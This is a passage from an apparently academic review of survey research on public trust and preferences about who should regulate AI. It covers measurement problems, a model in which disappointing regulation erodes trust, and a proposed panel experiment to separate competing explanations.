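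Zhang and Dafoe measured support for developing AI, which is further from the question of who should govern it, and trust could plausibly raise or lower that support. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) distinguish two reasons people may view AI favourably. Some may trust institutions to govern it responsibly, while others may distrust existing institutions and hope machines will do better. If both reasons are common, their effects could cancel out. Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, but could not test either explanation because the survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace any institution.

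The AIMS and seven-country surveys are harder to reconcile, because both analyses predicted demand for restrictions with risk held constant. On the same scale, their estimates conflict over companies but not necessarily over government. Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis of the seven-country survey compared people with high and low trust. In the AIMS survey, the coefficient for slowing AI was 0.08 when trust in government was measured with a single question. If the high- and low-trust groups were about two standard deviations apart, that implies a gap of 0.16 standard deviations in support, or about 0.26 points on the seven-country survey's seven-point scale. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated 0.12 points, but their 95% confidence interval reached 0.28, so both results could be right.

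For trust in companies, the matching AIMS coefficient of −0.10 implies that people with high trust should support regulation about 0.33 points less. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated that they supported it 0.13 points more, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.29. The two ranges come close but do not overlap, even allowing for the uncertainty in the AIMS estimate.

Different outcome measures may explain this conflict too, since people who trust AI companies have more reason to oppose a slowdown than to deny that AI needs any regulation. The conflict could also come from differences in country or survey date. Running the seven-country regression on only its 2,012 American respondents would show whether country is responsible.

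### What people were asked to trust

The AIMS survey asked how much people trusted "governments" as a part of AI systems, without saying which governments. An American might have thought of the US government, the Chinese government or governments in general. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in the respondent's own government but did not mention AI. Pew asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

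The AIMS question asked about "governments" in the abstract and did little to separate trust in government from trust in companies. Answers to it correlated slightly more strongly with the measure of trust in AI companies (0.68) than with the three-question measure of trust in government (0.64), even though the question was part of the government measure. The question seems to have captured a general willingness to trust whoever is involved in AI.

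Question wording affects measured trust in governments more than in companies. In the AIMS survey, Americans rated governments' power to regulate AI far higher than their trust in governments, so a pollster who asks about power will find much more "trust" than one who asks about trust directly. For companies, the averages on the seven-point scales were similar, at 3.4 for trust and 3.2 for putting safety over profits. The average for creators' ability to control their AI must also have been about 3.4. Bullock and colleagues print 4.84, but only the lower figure fits their average for the whole measure.

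"Government authorities" can also mean different things in different settings. When government regulates AI in policing, one part of the state supervises another. Respondents still preferred government over firms more strongly for policing than for the workplace, although people who distrust the police might want outsiders to make the rules. Respondents may have pictured a legislature or a court.

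### How a trust ranking becomes a preference

Wilczek and colleagues misread Zhang and Dafoe's confidence ratings as showing that Americans prefer industry-led regulation. They contrasted this with another survey, which had found a stronger preference for government regulation in Germany. Because the United States scores low on uncertainty avoidance and Germany scores fairly high, the contrast seemed to support their wider argument that culture shapes whom people want to regulate AI. But when Lundgren and Tallberg gave Americans and Germans the same choice, both preferred government to firms, though Germans did so more strongly.

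Ranking institutions by trust would also have given the wrong prediction in the seven-country survey. People generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, but overall they preferred government rules. They may think of rule-making as the government's job. In the regression equation for relative trust, that belief would raise the constant, which sets the overall level of support, without changing how much support varies with trust. A majority can therefore prefer the institution it trusts less, even if trust affects how strongly each person prefers it.

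Sargent and colleagues made a similar inference when they asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" advanced AI and reported the answers under the heading "Who should oversee advanced AI?" They asked it this way because they thought the public would find it easier to answer than an abstract question about governance.

### Answers from a single questionnaire

In most of these studies, people answered the questions about trust and governance in one sitting. A bad mood or a habit of agreeing can affect both answers and create a correlation between them, a problem called common source bias. Bullock and colleagues checked for it with Harman's test, which estimates how much of the variation in all the answers a single factor could explain. The result was 37%, below the usual warning level of 50%. They rightly treat this as only suggestive, because a shared habit could inflate the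 correlation between two questions without explaining most of the variation across the whole survey.

Careless answers usually have the opposite effect, since random responses weaken correlations. To check attention, Lundgren and Tallberg told respondents to ignore the apparent question and select only "Radio" and "TikTok". About 39% failed, including more than half of the Indian sample. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences between proposals. Inattention could also have weakened the measured link between trust and demand for regulation, which makes the study's null result a little less convincing.

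### When regulation changes trust

A single survey also cannot show whether trust came before the preference. Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues (2023), in *Externalities and the Erosion of Trust*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, propose that disappointing regulation causes distrust. In their model, people differ in how much they worry about a shared problem, such as an epidemic. The government sets one rule that reflects the average level of worry, and each person compares it with the rule they would have chosen. Person *i*'s distrust of the government is

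*D*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ) − *V*ᵢ(*r*)

where *r* is the strictness of the actual rule, *r*ᵢ is the strictness that person *i* wants, and *V*ᵢ is how well off that person expects to be under each rule if everyone obeys it.

In a simplified example, suppose a rule of strictness *r* gives someone a benefit of *w* × *r*, where *w* is how much they worry, and imposes a burden of *r*³/3. They prefer the rule where *r*² = *w*. A person with the average worry of 4 wants a strictness of 2, and the government adopts it. A person with a worry of 1 wanted a strictness of 1 and loses 1.33 compared with that rule. A person with a worry of 7 wanted about 2.65 but loses only 1.01, because the milder rule spares them some of the steeply rising burden. The less worried person therefore distrusts the government more, though both are equally far from the average worry. Daniele and colleagues prove that this asymmetry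 holds generally if the burden rises steeply enough and the benefits of stricter behaviour level off enough.

If the government sets a strictness of only 0.5, the less worried person loses 0.21 and the more worried one loses 8.89. In a country that has barely regulated AI, the people who most want rules would therefore have the most reason to distrust the government. This would create a negative link between trust in government and demand for regulation, which could hide a positive effect of trust on demand. In a country with very strict rules, the link would be positive, so a survey that pools countries with different AI laws could find no link on average.

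In June 2020, after the first lockdowns, Daniele and colleagues tested their theory in a survey experiment with about 2,000 adults in each of Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They randomly assigned some respondents to answer questions about the COVID-19 pandemic before rating their trust in institutions and other people, and the rest to answer the trust questions first. Answering the pandemic questions first lowered trust in the European Union by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in other people by 0.12. It had no clear overall effect on trust in the national government or politicians.

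The results depended on how worried people were about their own health. Among the least worried third, thinking about the pandemic lowered trust in politicians by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in the national government by 0.07, though the second result was only marginally significant. Among the most worried third, trust in both barely changed, while trust in other people fell by about 0.18. This fits the theory that less worried people blame the government for strict rules, while more worried people blame people who break them.

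However, the experiment changed what people were thinking about, not the rules themselves. The overall fall in political trust was clearest for the European Union, although the theory concerns the governments that set the rules. Daniele and colleagues had not planned to compare people by how worried they were. They also asked about worry among the pandemic questions, which the two groups answered at different points in the survey, and this timing may have affected the answers. The study makes it plausible that disappointment with policy reduces trust, but its evidence is only indirect.

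It also shows that question order can matter. Answering a few questions about the pandemic first changed some kinds of trust by about 0.1 standard deviations, as large as some of the coefficients in the AIMS survey. Lundgren and Tallberg measured trust after respondents had made nine choices about AI policy. If those choices lowered everyone's trust equally, the links between trust and policy preferences would be unaffected, but the COVID-19 results suggest that the change in trust might depend on how worried people were.

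### What experiments and panels can add

An experiment can show whether people care who regulates AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, naming government authorities as the regulator raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 2.9 percentage points. This understates the preference for government over firms in a direct choice, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals named the same kind of regulator. The overall effect must therefore come from the other 57%, in which people chose the government proposal about 52.5% of the time. By the same calculation, they chose a safety proposal over an innovation proposal about 61% of the time.

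Even this small preference for government might be unrelated to trust. The word "government" also suggests elections, legal powers and courts, and respondents may value any of these without expecting officials to be honest or competent. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would need to keep the regulator the same and vary how trustworthy it appears.

Other experiments varied who spoke for a policy or technology. Naming Bernie Sanders lowered support for public ownership of AI companies in Verasight's survey, while the source of the information made little difference in Frewer and colleagues' experiment on genetically modified food. The contrast suggests that a familiar politician's name may affect opinions more than the type of organisation does, but neither experiment varied who would govern the technology.

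A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could help show whether trust or preferences about AI governance change first. The surveys before and after the 2025 change of president sampled different people, so they cannot show whether the Republicans who gained trust in the government were the ones who became more willing to let it test AI. If trust shapes preference, people who lose trust in the government by spring should become less willing to let it regulate AI by autumn. If disappointment shapes trust, people who want stricter rules in spring and do not get them should trust the government less by autumn. A panel can compare each person's answers over time, but it cannot rule out every other cause, since a scandal could change both attitudes.

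### A study that could separate the four accounts

A decisive study would combine a panel with an experiment. Each participant would complete three short interviews, several weeks apart. The first would record their politics and ask how likely and how serious they think particular harms from AI are, such as accidents, deliberate misuse and job losses. In the second, they would separately rate the competence and honesty of their national government, AI companies, an international agency and the military, using questions worded identically for each institution.

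In the third interview, participants would have to choose who should decide whether a powerful new AI model is safe to release. Researchers would ask separately how strict the rules should be, to distinguish how much regulation people want from whom they want in charge. In the main test, the options would be a government agency and a body run by AI companies. Both would have the same legal powers and judge models case by case, so participants could not know in advance what either would decide.

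Before choosing, participants would read a track record for the government agency and one for the industry body. Each body's rate of catching unsafe products would be set separately and at random to either nine in ten or four in ten. Half the participants, chosen at random, would also read about an AI failure that caused serious harm, and the rest about a minor one, making eight versions in all. The table shows the results expected under each account.

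| Account | Link between earlier answers and the choice | Effect of what people read |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the governor they trust more | Relative trust predicts the choice among people with the same risk beliefs | Each body gains support when its record is good. Two bad records produce the same split as two good ones |
| Distrust creates demand for regulation | People who distrust companies want stricter rules, even if they also distrust the government | A bad industry record increases demand for strict rules, even when the government's record is also bad |
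| Risk beliefs do most of the work | Risk beliefs predict both answers, and trust adds almost nothing | The serious failure changes the answers much more than the track records do |
| Politics and nationality shape both | The link between trust and choice almost disappears among people who share a party and a country | Track records have little effect, and most people choose as others in their party and country do |

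Because people would be randomly assigned track records to read, researchers could estimate the records' total effect without controlling for risk beliefs. If a bad industry record made AI seem more dangerous and so increased demand for strict rules, that increase would count as part of the effect. If participants rated both bodies again after making their choice, researchers could see whether the records had changed their trust.

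Researchers would need about 3,100 people in the third interview to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the choice at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing two bad records with two good ones uses only half the sample, so that test would need about 6,300 people. Testing whether the results differ between countries would require roughly that many in each country.

The experiment would test trust in invented bodies, which may work differently from trust built up over many years in a real government. Repeating the interviews after a change of government would help, because real trust would then rise for some participants and fall for others. Researchers could also test for reverse causation by randomly assigning participants to read an accurate account of either an AI law their government had passed or one it had abandoned. If the most worried people trusted the government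 less after reading about the abandoned law, that would be direct evidence that wanting regulation affects trust.
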